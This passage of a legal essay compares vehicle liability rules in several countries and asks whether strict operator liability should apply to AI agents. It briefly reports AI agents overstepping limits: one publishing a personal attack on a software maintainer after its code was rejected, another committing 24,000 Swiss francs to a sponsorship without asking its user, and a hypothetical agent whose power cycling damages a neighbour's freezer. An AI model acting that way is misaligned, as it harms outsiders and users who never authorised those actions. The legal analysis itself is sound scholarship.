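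The group's conclusions, published in May 2024 as AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ (2024), include a concern about incentives. Human drivers have a reason to be careful because they are liable if they are not, but manufacturers have little reason to spend money exceeding the safety standards if courts usually find no defect in vehicles that meet them. The members did not agree on a remedy. They asked the transport ministry to review operator liability again before robotaxis arrived, which they expected in early 2026, and called for a new review of property damage. Some members thought that merely owning a Level 5 car is not control over its operation, while others saw no reason to treat private owners of these cars differently from owners today.

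### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

The ministry (国土交通省) published *ロボットタクシー導入等に向けた自動運転における自賠法上の損害賠償責任に関する検討会 報告書* (2025) on 30 April 2025. In it, a new panel kept the 2018 position and applied it to driverless taxis and buses. The operator is the company that carries the passengers or, where no commercial service is viable, the municipality or non-profit body that does so.

Passengers are not operators, because they have a contractual right to reach their destination but no right to use the vehicle. Even a passenger who presses a stop button only sends the system a request. Companies that run booking apps are not operators either, since they only arrange the ride. A contractor that runs the vehicles day to day for the transport company normally isn't an operator, because its position resembles that of an employed driver. If the contractor takes a vehicle out for its own purposes, it may become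 an operator, but under the 1964 decision the transport company would usually remain one too. The panel wanted victims to be able to tell from the outside whom to claim from.

Hiring a contractor does not make the three things easier for the transport company to prove. If the contractor carelessly fails to install an update, repair the vehicle or check the remote monitoring equipment, the company cannot prove due care. If a lost connection disables the monitoring and causes an accident, the vehicle may count as defective, and the company may also be at fault if the person monitoring the vehicle did not end the trip.

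Few accidents have tested these rules, because the services are still rare. By May 2026 the authorities had issued 12 permits for Level 4 operation, according to デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's plan for new transport services. Some robotaxi companies aim to start in fiscal year 2027. The plan calls for stronger cybersecurity and a body to investigate accidents with automated vehicles, and notes that it is hard to establish afterwards why an AI system made a particular driving decision. Article 3 shifts that problem from the victim, who would bear it under ordinary negligence rules, to the operator, who has to prove that nothing was wrong with the vehicle. A similar rule for AI agents would put the burden on the operator when nobody can reconstruct an agent's decisions, and this may be the most useful feature of the Japanese rule for agents.

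### The shuttle accident in Japan

Suppose the driverless shuttle from the German example has the same accident in a Japanese town. A software fault sends it into a cyclist and an oncoming car, injuring the cyclist and all twelve passengers.

The transport company is the operator, even though it only leases the shuttle. It can prove that it serviced the vehicle, installed every update and kept the monitoring link working. But the cyclist and the other driver did nothing wrong, so the company has no one to blame except perhaps the manufacturer's programmers, and if it blames them, it admits that the shuttle was defective. It therefore has to compensate all thirteen injured people. It does not have to pay for the bicycle or the oncoming car, because their owners cannot prove that it was negligent. To recover from the manufacturer, the owners would have to show that the shuttle was defective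 when the manufacturer delivered it.

Suppose an intruder takes over the shuttle by radio and steers it into the cyclist and the car. If the company kept its security up to date, it is no longer the operator, and the thirteen can claim from the government programme. The owners of the bicycle and the car can claim from the intruder, if he is found, or try to prove a case against the manufacturer. If the company ignored a security update, it is probably still the operator, and it cannot prove due care.

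After the software fault, a German keeper would also have to pay for the bicycle and the car, but could rely on liability caps that Article 3 does not contain. After the hack, a careful company would probably escape liability in both countries, in Germany because the intruder would be liable instead, and in Japan because the company would no longer be the operator.

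## How Britain, France and the United States place the loss

Germany and Japan place the loss first on whoever runs the vehicle. Britain places it first on the insurer if the vehicle was driving itself, France on the driver or the person in charge of the vehicle, and most American states on a careless driver.

### Britain's insurer-first rule

In Britain, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, its insurer is liable, even if the vehicle was only one of several causes. This rule is in Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, *Automated vehicles* (2022) in the official consolidated text. It drops the usual requirement to prove fault, so a claimant does not have to show that the owner was careless or that the software was defective.

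Britain accepted liability without fault for machines while refusing it for human motorists. This matters for AI agents because it shows that a country can adopt such a rule for autonomous systems without changing its general attitude to fault.

The insurer pays for death, injury and property damage, but not for damage to the vehicle, to goods it was carrying for payment or to property in the insured person's care. Injury claims have no cap. Property damage claims are capped at the amount of property cover that motorists must buy, which the government set at 1.2 million pounds in 2016. People injured by their own self-driving car can also claim, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself at the wrong moment. Japanese owners cannot claim for their own injuries under Article 3.

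A victim's carelessness reduces the award, as in Germany. English courts normally set the reduction by comparing the fault of the two sides, which is awkward when one side is a machine. The 2018 Act solves this by treating the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. A statute on AI agents could do the same, since an agent cannot be negligent in law either.

A policy may exclude cover for insured people who altered the software in a way the policy prohibits, or who failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. But the insurer cannot use either exclusion against an outsider. It has to pay the outsider first, and can then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. (It can also claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.)

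The Act contains no defence for hacking, but its definitions may allow one. A vehicle counts as driving itself only in a mode in which no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. If an intruder steered the vehicle by radio, the insurer could argue that an individual was controlling it and that the rule did not apply. That argument would be much weaker if the intruder had only corrupted the map.

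The rule covers only vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was still empty in May 2026, five years after the rule took effect. Britain's rule is therefore a carefully drafted model, but there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

### Britain's two responsible companies

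The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds two roles. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the Act provides for a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems. Both must be reputable, financially sound and competent.

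The self-driving entity roughly corresponds to an AI agent's developer, and the licensed operator to its deployer. But neither role makes a company liable to the victims of a crash. The insurer still compensates them, and the 2024 Act relies on the government to keep the companies careful. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, before anyone is hurt. Britain has in effect separated compensation from prevention, whereas the German and Japanese rules use one person's liability for both.

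Part 1 of the Act, which creates both roles, was not yet in force at the end of May 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has passed both Houses of Parliament. The consultation on a draft ran until 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*.

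Most of Part 5, which allows permits for automated taxi and bus services, has been in force since 15 May 2026. The government grants the permits, but in London it needs the consent of the city's transport authority, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that by 4 September no operator there had completed the first stage of getting a permit. Uber and the British company Wayve had begun carrying paying passengers on 3 September, but under the older rules for minicabs. A licensed driver sits in every car, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the journey. A pedestrian hit by one of these cars would therefore still have to prove negligence.

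The insurer-first rule should come into use with the first vehicles that have no safety driver. The government opened a pilot scheme for these vehicles in May 2026. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires them to be listed, which the law firm Shoosmiths confirms means registration under the 2018 Act.

### France and the "involved" vehicle

France had a form of strict liability for vehicles long before its present law. In the *Jand'heur* decision of 1930, its highest civil court held that the custodian (*gardien*) of a vehicle, meaning whoever has the use and control of it, is liable for the damage it causes. Custodians could still avoid liability by proving force majeure, and they could argue that the victim was at fault. UNJF, a French university law course, describes the result as an ever-growing mass of complicated litigation that left victims badly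 compensated.

Parliament responded with the *Loi n° 85-677 du 5 juillet 1985*, known as the Badinter law after the justice minister who promoted it. It covers every traffic accident in which a motor vehicle is "involved" (*impliqué*), except for trains and for trams on their own tracks. French courts consider a vehicle involved if it played any part in the accident, even without touching anyone. The driver or custodian cannot rely on force majeure or the act of a third party.

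An injured pedestrian, cyclist or passenger can recover even if they were careless. They lose the claim only if they deliberately sought the harm or if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. The courts reserve the term "inexcusable fault" for deliberate and exceptionally serious conduct that exposes the victim, without good reason, to a danger they should have recognised. Victims who are under 16, over 70 or at least 80 per cent disabled lose the claim only if they deliberately sought the harm.

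Suppose a woman of forty, looking at her phone, steps into the road against a red light, and a florist's van hits her and breaks her leg. The driver was careful. In France she would be compensated in full. In Germany she would receive less, and in Japan possibly nothing. In England she would have no claim, because only she was careless.

Drivers get less protection, because their own fault reduces or removes compensation for their injuries. Any victim's fault also reduces or removes compensation for damaged property. An Assemblée nationale document describes a draft reform that would have given injured drivers some of the advantages pedestrians have and extended the law to trains and trams.

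The unequal treatment rests on the sensible idea that people who bring a dangerous machine to the road should answer for how they use it, while people on foot bring no comparable danger. A law on AI agents could draw a similar line. If somebody else's agent deletes a customer's records, the customer is like the pedestrian. Two firms whose agents harm each other while negotiating a contract are more like two drivers, and the care each firm took could affect what it recovers.

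French insurance rules also cover theft. Every policy must cover the liability of anyone who drives the vehicle or has custody of it, even without permission, and the insurer can then seek repayment from the thief. If an intruder took over a driverless shuttle in France, lawyers might dispute whether the transport company or the intruder was its custodian, but the shuttle's insurer would probably have to pay either way. A guarantee fund pays injured people when the person responsible is unknown or uninsured.

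The 1985 law also sets deadlines. The insurer must make an injured victim an offer within eight months of the accident, although the offer can be provisional if the insurer does not yet know the lasting effects of the injury. An insurer that misses the deadline owes interest at twice the legal rate. If a court finds the offer plainly inadequate, the insurer must also pay the guarantee fund up to 15 per cent of the award. A victim who accepts an offer can withdraw within fifteen days, and payment is due a month after that period ends. These deadlines do not help a victim who has suffered only property damage.

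### Fault and ownership in the United States

American law generally requires the injured person to prove that the driver was negligent. Some states also hold the owner liable for letting the driver use the car.

In 1920, Florida's supreme court classed the car as a "dangerous instrumentality", a thing so dangerous that its owner is liable for how others use it. The legislature later limited what private owners owe when they lend a car, ordinarily to $100,000 per injured person and $300,000 per accident. A New York statute makes owners liable, without a cap, for the negligence of anyone who drives with their express or implied permission. California has a similar statute with a low cap, which for decades was $15,000 per injured person.

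An owner in these states can be liable without being at fault, but only if the driver was careless. The rules therefore impose a kind of vicarious liability without requiring an employment relationship, and they leave the victim of a blameless driver without compensation. They also fit driverless vehicles badly. If the software of a leased shuttle misreads a shadow and the shuttle hits a cyclist, there is no driver whose negligence could make the owner liable. The cyclist would have to prove that the transport company was careless or that the shuttle was defective, unless a court treated the software's error like a driver's mistake. An owner rule for AI agents would have the same problem.

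### The release of rental firms

State owner-liability rules applied to rental companies until Congress ended that in 2005 with the Graves Amendment. The text, govinfo's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, provides that a company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is not liable under state law merely because it owns the vehicle. The protection applies to harm during the rental period and extends to the company's affiliates. It also covered earlier accidents if the victim had not yet sued.

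The amendment has two exceptions. The company loses its protection if it was itself negligent or committed a crime, for instance by sending out a car with worn brakes or renting to a visibly drunk customer. States may still require owners to carry insurance and penalise rental firms that do not. In *Garcia v. Vanguard Car Rental* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the amendment and read the second exception narrowly, refusing to count Florida's owner liability as an insurance requirement.

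Supporters of the amendment argued that a rental company cannot supervise its customers after they drive away, so making it pay for their driving punishes a business that did nothing wrong. They added that all customers bore the cost through higher prices, even in states without such a rule. Their best example was New York, where liability was uncapped and several carmakers' finance companies had stopped leasing cars, blaming the statute.

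Opponents answered that when a customer with little money or insurance cripples a pedestrian, the amendment shifts the loss from the rental company to the pedestrian. The company can insure against such accidents, include the cost in its prices and demand better insurance from its customers. Opponents also objected to Congress overriding the states' own choice. On compensation, the opponents have the better argument. The supporters' point about control is stronger, but it does not explain why the company should not contribute to the cost of a risk it profits from. The German government made the same point about profit in its bill on electric scooters.

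Companies that supply AI agents by subscription could ask for the same release, on the grounds that the customer sets the task and supplies the passwords, just as a driver chooses the route and the speed. At PocketOS, a rule like the Graves Amendment would have left the maker of Cursor liable only for its own negligence, not merely for supplying the agent.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a car rental company in 2005 could not observe its car once the customer drove away. A supplier that runs an agent on its own servers can record what the agent does, block dangerous commands, correct a fault for all its customers overnight and stop the agent mid-task. The supporters' main argument therefore applies poorly to such a supplier, and better to a company that gives customers a copy of an agent to run on their own machines. A legislature that still wanted to protect suppliers could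 protect only those that insure against the harm their agents do, a condition Congress did not impose on rental firms.

### Five countries compared

The British row covers only vehicles listed as self-driving.

| Country | Who pays first | Main defences | Harms covered | Caps on liability | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper | Force majeure; use without the keeper's consent; victim's fault reduces the award | Injury and property | €5 million for people, €1 million for property; double for automated driving | Compulsory |
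| Japan | Operator | Proof of due care, another person's fault and no defect | Injury only | None in Article 3 | Compulsory; government programme for stolen cars |
| Britain | Insurer | Victim's fault reduces the award | Injury and property | Property only, £1.2 million | Compulsory; owner pays if a public body is exempt |
| France | Driver or custodian | For injured non-drivers, almost none; for drivers and property, the victim's own fault | Injury and property | None in the 1985 law | Compulsory, including for unauthorised drivers; guarantee fund |
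| United States | Careless driver; in some states also the owner, but not a careful rental firm | No negligence by the driver; victim's fault | Injury and property | None on drivers; on owners, none in New York, fixed sums in California and for private lenders in Florida | Compulsory in most states, often with low minimums |

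## Whether the reasons for strict liability on the road apply to AI agents

These countries differ on who pays first, but the case for making an operator pay without fault rests on much the same claims everywhere:

- Some accidents happen however careful the operator is.
- The operator creates the risk and gains from it.
- The people at risk can do little to protect themselves.
- Fault is expensive to prove.
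- The operator can insure against the loss more easily than the victim can.

Whether each claim holds may depend on the AI agent. Suppose the florist from the earlier examples has an agent that controls her shop's equipment, and she tells it to cut the electricity bill. Overnight it switches the flower coolers off and on every few minutes to avoid expensive peaks in demand. Each restart makes the voltage dip on a supply shared with the bakery next door, and by morning the dips have burnt out the bakery's freezer and spoiled its stock. The florist had followed the manual, limited the agent to her own equipment and tested it for a month. She also uses a chatbot to draft letters to customers, and reads every letter before sending it.

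### Testing the reasons

Care does not remove the risk from the cooler agent. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that any AI system makes mistakes if people use it often enough, and that small gains in reliability require ever larger investments. A deployer could in theory prevent the damage by checking everything the agent does, but would then have little reason to use an agent. The florist does check every letter, so a false statement gets out only if she misses it, and negligence law can already judge how carefully she read.

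She profits from both tools. Herbosch sees a complication, because other people often get part of the benefit of an AI system. A car that drives itself well makes the road safer for everyone, and a tool for drug research may help future patients. Deployers who pay for all the harm but receive only some of the benefit may do less of something useful than they should, so he would have society bear part of the cost through compulsory insurance or subsidies. His point is fair for drug research but weak when the benefit is a lower electricity bill. It also applies to vehicles. A bus benefits many people besides its keeper, and German law does not reduce the keeper's liability for that reason.

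The baker did not know that the agent existed and could not have protected the freezer from it. Herbosch gives the examples of a patient whose doctor relies on an AI reading of a scan, and a cyclist hit by a partly automated car. Making such people bear the loss does not make them more careful, because there is nothing they could do differently. Yao describes a real case from February 2026, in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer after failing to get its code accepted. The maintainer could have prevented the attack only by accepting the code. (The person running the agent may be liable even without strict liability, since letting it publish unread posts about strangers looks careless.) A customer who receives one of the florist's letters is better able to protect herself, because she can write back and dispute it.

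The bakery would also struggle to prove fault. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, warns that harm from a machine that learns may not trace back to anything wrongful that its designer, manufacturer or user did. Proving fault also depends on how broadly a court describes the foreseeable risk. Huberman contrasts two British cases about burns. In one, a worker left an open manhole unattended with lamps beside it, and children dropped a lamp in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In the other, a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, and an explosion burnt an employee. The employer was not liable because the court found that only splashing was foreseeable. The bakery would have to show that an agent in charge of electrical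 equipment might damage other equipment if the court took the broad approach, or that somebody should have thought of voltage dips if it took the narrow one.

Herbosch takes the broad approach and thinks today's systems usually satisfy it. He finds causation harder. Even a well-made agent sometimes errs, so the bakery cannot easily show that better training would have saved its freezer. Patients who sue their doctors have a similar problem, and some courts compensate them for a lost chance of recovery. The florist's logs of what the agent did might make proof easier than it would be against a human, who leaves no timestamped record of each step, but the bakery doesn't have those logs.

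The letters raise none of these difficulties. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended it after others questioned whether the opinions existed. The court penalised the lawyers for their own conduct and did not need to know why the model had invented the cases.

Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability cover to small businesses. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, doubts that anyone can set sensible premiums for unforeseeable risks. This problem is more serious for AI agents than for cars, because insurers have a century of data on car accidents.

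Profit and insurability apply to almost everything a business does, including the florist's use of a ladder, so they cannot justify a stricter rule for agents than for ladders. Unlike the letters, the cooler agent can cause harm even when a careful person uses it, and the baker can neither avoid that harm nor easily prove who was at fault.

### The agent as an employee

A legislature that accepts these reasons could base strict liability on agency law instead of vehicle law. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior 2020) treats an AI system as an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of a principal. Lior argues that the human principal must pay damages because the system cannot. This liability should be strict, in Lior's view, because the principal is the only party the law can influence and is best placed to prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the agent.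 If the florist is the principal, she pays for the freezer, just as a German keeper would. Lior's reasons are close to those given for vehicles, so comparing the AI system to an employee instead of a vehicle changes the legal label more than the result.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, takes the comparison between deployers and employers more literally. Huberman argues that because employers are liable only for their employees' wrongs, deployers should be liable only when the machine does something that would have been wrong for a person. Making deployers pay for every harm would be "absolute liability", which Huberman considers foreign to tort law. If a self-driving car missed a stop sign and injured a pedestrian, a court would judge the car's conduct without examining its code, by asking whether a reasonable driver would have noticed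 the sign.

Huberman argues that courts can find that a machine committed a wrong without deciding whether it has a mind, because tort law judges outward conduct rather than states of mind. The argument borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the best way to beat a chess computer is to treat it as a player who wants to win, rather than to work through its program. Huberman acknowledges that the machine's agency is a legal fiction, and defends the fiction partly because it spares the parties an expensive dispute about algorithms.

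The stop sign is an easy case because courts know what to expect of a driver, but the standard for the freezer is much less clear. A reasonable shopkeeper has probably never heard of voltage dips and would not be at fault for restarting her coolers. A reasonable building engineer would know better. The florist's liability therefore depends on which of them the agent replaced, and arguably it replaced neither, since no human would stay in the shop all night to work the switches. The court could instead compare the agent with other agents. Herbosch similarly argues that a doctor may be negligent for using a system that outperforms human doctors if a better system was available. But then the court would have to study AI systems after all, which removes much of the advantage of comparing the agent with a human.

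The harm must also be a typical risk of using the machine. Huberman relies on *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken Coast Guard sailor turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock. The government had to pay because drunken sailors regularly crossed the dock on their way to the ship. It would not have had to pay if he had damaged something in the street on his way back. The harm caused by the florist's agent easily meets this test, since damage to electrical equipment is a typical risk of letting software switch it on and off.

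The comparison also does not settle who the employer is. Ryan Abbott, whose work Huberman discusses, imagines a computer-operated crane that drops a steel frame on a passer-by. Like Huberman, he would judge the computer's conduct as if it were a worker's, but he would make the manufacturer pay.

### Tigers, dogs and explosives

Animals are another unpredictable thing that people keep for their own purposes. Under the common law rules that Lior sets out, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the kind of harm such animals typically do. A dog's owner is strictly liable only after having reason to know that this dog is unusually dangerous, which is why lawyers say that every dog gets one free bite. If the law treated the cooler agent like a wild animal, the florist would have to pay for the first freezer. If the law treated it like a dog, she would have to pay for the first freezer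 only if the bakery proved that she was careless, but she would be strictly liable for a second.

Lior rejects the analogy because nobody can reliably tell a tame AI system from a wild one. Developers have trained all of these systems, and even a system with a harmless purpose can behave unpredictably. She adds that choosing between the two classes hardly matters, since both will usually lead to strict liability. That underrates the effect of the free bite, which would leave the bakery with its loss. The free bite also makes less sense for software than for dogs, because an accident with one copy of an agent is evidence about every copy, while one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs. If the same agent had already ruined a freezer in another city, the florist and the bakery would argue about whether the florist should have heard of it, and the case would again depend on how careful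 she had been.

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as using explosives. Rachum-Twaig applies the six factors in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, to AI systems. A court asks whether the risk is high, whether the harm is likely to be great, whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, whether the activity is uncommon, whether it is unsuited to the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Rachum-Twaig finds that only the third factor, that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, clearly favours strict liability. AI systems may well cause less harm than the people they replace, they are becoming common, and they are valuable. Some uses might be unsuited to the place, such as a medical system treating patients without human supervision. One factor is ordinarily not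 enough, so the florist would owe nothing under this doctrine. Huberman agrees that using autonomous machines is not abnormally dangerous.

But driving would also do badly on this test, because it is common and useful, and German law still makes the keepers of cars strictly liable. So the test shows that most agents are unlike explosives, but not whether they are like cars. A few agents might pass it, such as one that probes other companies' live networks for weaknesses.

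### The agent as an ordinary tool

Herbosch thinks that lawyers exaggerate how new these problems are. The law already treats an agent as a tool, like other software, and he would adjust the existing rules rather than replace them. He comes close to the vehicle rule when he says that developers and deployers should be strictly liable to victims who cannot protect themselves. But he rejects strict liability for deployers as too rigid. He would make a deployer's duty of care depend on how freely, and with how much information, the deployer chose to rely on the agent. A doctor who understands the limits of a simple classification tool would be almost strictly liable for its errors, while someone who uses a system too complex to understand would have a lighter duty. Developers would be strictly liable in most cases.

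The florist is not an engineer, and the manual did not mention voltage dips, so under this approach she probably would not have to pay. The bakery would claim from the developer instead. Herbosch's rule gives developers a good reason to explain their products, because a well-informed deployer bears more of the liability.

The rule is odd from the bakery's point of view, though, because the deployer's duty is lightest for the most complex agents, which outsiders have the most reason to fear. Herbosch concedes that negligence liability may give the deployers of such systems too little reason to act responsibly. The flexibility he wants also mainly concerns how the florist and the developer should divide the loss, and the bakery's claim does not have to depend on that. The florist could pay the bakery first and then seek a contribution from the developer, as in German vehicle law.

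### Doubts about every standard rule

Rachum-Twaig argues that none of strict liability, negligence or compulsory no-fault insurance can deal with AI systems on its own. In the economic theory he follows, strict liability should fall on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them. A manufacturer usually knows more about its product than the buyer does. But if nobody can foresee what an AI system will do, nobody is better placed to make that comparison, and liability cannot force people to learn what is impossible to know. Negligence requires a court to weigh the cost of a precaution against the size and likelihood of the harm, and the court may know none of these. No-fault insurance avoids both problems, but it is easiest to organise for things that stay in one country, as cars mostly do. If an American company makes an AI system that a British company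 operates for a Japanese customer, all three countries would have to join the scheme.

He would supplement the existing rules with fixed duties to monitor the system, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and updating it. Anyone who neglected these duties would be liable, while anyone who fulfilled them would be liable only if the victim proved negligence. If the florist had an alarm and a cut-off switch and had installed every update, the bakery would probably recover nothing from her. A practical advantage is that a court can establish whether a cut-off switch existed more easily than whether the florist was careful in general.

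Rachum-Twaig's argument about knowledge is less convincing for deployers than for manufacturers. The florist did not foresee the voltage dips, but she knew that she was leaving an agent in charge of electrical equipment overnight, which the baker did not know. Rachum-Twaig accepts that operators sometimes know more than victims, for example with medical robots. He also considers the argument that manufacturers should pay because they profit, and replies that users may gain more from these systems than manufacturers do. If so, fairness is a reason to make the deployer pay.

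### Rules that depend on how people use the agent

Yao would base the liability rule on how the user and the agent worked together. If the user controls every step, the agent is a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao applies the law on independent contractors. If the agent abandons the user's goal for another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", for whose acts the employer is not liable, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. To tell these cases apart, a court would read the agent's logs and check whether a chain of steps connects the harmful act to the user's goal.

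One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao sees this as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The man's liability depends on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the means. The companies that let the agent make such a commitment without asking him may be liable.

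The cooler agent belongs in the same category because it restarted the coolers to lower the bill, so the florist would probably not have to pay. The bakery could argue that the supplier should have made the agent ask before doing anything that might affect outsiders, but that helps only if someone could have recognised that the restarts might do so.

Under Yao's rules, the more independently the agent acts, the less its user owes. Vehicle law takes almost the opposite approach, since German keepers and Japanese firms can remain liable even when the driver ignores their wishes. Yao's rules may be fair between the florist and her supplier, but they mean that the bakery has to obtain and interpret the logs before it knows whom to sue. Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where such evidence is unavailable.

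### Which agents are most like vehicles

The vehicle rule suits an agent best when the agent can affect people who have no dealings with its deployer and nobody reviews its individual actions. Agents that control buildings and machinery fit this description, as do agents that probe outside computer systems. PocketOS's coding agent fits less well, and the florist's chatbot fits worst. The coding agent was working on PocketOS's own data, and the rental firms had chosen the company as their supplier and agreed to its terms.

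As Herbosch notes, a tool that reads scans may work almost alone or merely assist a doctor, so a law would have to classify uses rather than products. Human review is an unreliable test for this, though it seems the natural one. Yao warns that users may get used to confirmation requests, and a deployer could avoid strict liability by paying someone to approve every request without checking it.

German law offers a simpler test. It exempts slow vehicles based on their top speed, whatever their speed at the time. The equivalent test for agents would be what their credentials allow them to change, whether or not somebody approves each action. A chatbot that cannot send the florist's letters would be exempt, while an email agent would be covered even if she read every message first. That is hard on deployers who review everything carefully, although they should also have fewer claims to pay.

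## Proposals and laws on the liability of AI operators

In 2020 the European Parliament voted to make the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, much as Germany does with vehicle keepers. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a weaker rule instead and withdrew it in 2025. Japan and the United States have so far relied mainly on negligence and product liability, although some members of Congress want stricter rules for AI agents.

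### Europe's plan for operator liability

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) argues for strict liability and recounts how the idea developed. Bertolini writes that in 2017 Parliament asked for strict or risk-based liability for whoever controls a robot and benefits from it, along with compulsory insurance and a fund for victims who could find nobody liable.

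In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended strict liability for the operators of AI and other new technologies that can typically cause significant harm outside private premises. It identified operators by whether they control the technology and benefit from it, the same test Japanese courts apply to cars. The group also wanted to narrow or abolish the manufacturer's defence that nobody could have discovered a defect.

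Parliament turned these ideas into a draft regulation, which it attached to a resolution of 20 October 2020. Operators of high-risk systems would have had to carry insurance and pay for harm regardless of fault, unless they proved force majeure. The draft capped compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury, and at 1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Operators of all other AI systems would have been liable unless they proved that they had been careful, for instance by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and installing updates. They could not have defended themselves by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. If a system had several operators, which could include a company that controlled the technology in the background, the victim could have claimed the full amount from any of them.

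The rule for high-risk systems closely resembles the German rule for vehicle keepers, while the rule for other systems is more like the German rule for drivers, who owe nothing if they prove they were not at fault. The florist with the cooler agent would probably have come under the second rule. She could have shown that she had been careful, so the bakery would have had to pay for its own freezer.

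### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission regulated safety first, proposing the AI Act in 2021. The Act sets requirements that companies must meet before they put high-risk systems on the market, but contains no common rules on compensation. On 28 September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept each country's fault-based rules and made claims under them easier to prove. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, describes its two main measures. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that might have caused damage. They could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, unless the defendant disproved it.

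The directive would have helped the bakery only if the florist had been careless. If she had skipped the month of testing, for example, the bakery might not have had to show, under the presumption, that testing would have revealed the voltage dips. It would still have had to prove that skipping the tests was careless and that the restarts burnt out the freezer.

Parliament and the national governments suspended work on the proposal until they had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended a broader law that would cover general-purpose AI and other software, and combine fault-based and strict liability. Five months later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

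Parliament's internal market committee also wanted to drop the AI Liability Directive. Werner (2025) sets out its objections in *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. The committee called the directive premature because the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive had not yet taken full effect, and unnecessary because victims could already claim damages under national law. It complained that the Commission had relied on hypothetical cases, and feared that outside investors would fund lawsuits against small companies. It noted that only 8 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2023, against a target of 75 per cent for 2030, and argued that further liability could drive start-ups out of Europe.

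It was reasonable in early 2025 to wait and see how the new product liability rules worked. But businesses were slow to adopt AI even without the directive, so the adoption figures are little evidence of what effect it would have had. The right to claim damages under national law also does little for victims who cannot get the evidence they need, and the Commission had set out to solve that problem.

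The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*, it said that national governments were unlikely to agree. Parliament could have contested the withdrawal in court, but on 3 December its legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly against doing so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, explains that the centre-right firmly opposed a challenge, while progressive members gave it up to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit. The large majority is therefore weak evidence of the committee's views on AI liability.

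### One operator who pays

Bertolini finished his study in July 2025, before the directive's fate was decided. He concluded that adopting it unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. If it were withdrawn, each country would develop its own rules, as Germany had already done for automated driving. He expected much the same result if it were adopted, because courts would find the presumption complicated and of little use, and would return to the national rules they knew. But adoption would also leave the EU with an ineffective law that made it harder to pass a better one.

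Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for paying the victim. An accident may involve the developer, the company that runs the system and the people who work with it, and a different liability rule may apply to each. Finding out who caused what is slow and expensive. A single operator could insure against the risk, include the cost in its prices and recover money from the other companies involved. If the EU would not accept strict liability, his second choice was a clearly defined fault-based rule for high-risk systems, tied to the obligations in the AI Act.

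His main aim is compensation. He finds no evidence that product liability has made manufacturers invest more in safety, and thinks safety regulation and concern for reputation matter more. He expects strict liability to make operators treat accidents as a cost of doing business, but this is a prediction. Even his detailed case for operator liability contains little evidence that it would make AI agents safer.

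Limiting the rule to high-risk systems would also leave out many agents. The AI Act classifies most AI software by its purpose, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit. PocketOS's coding agent and the florist's cooler agent would probably not count as high-risk, although both could do serious damage. German vehicle law avoids this problem because it applies to a van whatever the van is carrying.

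### The debate in 2026

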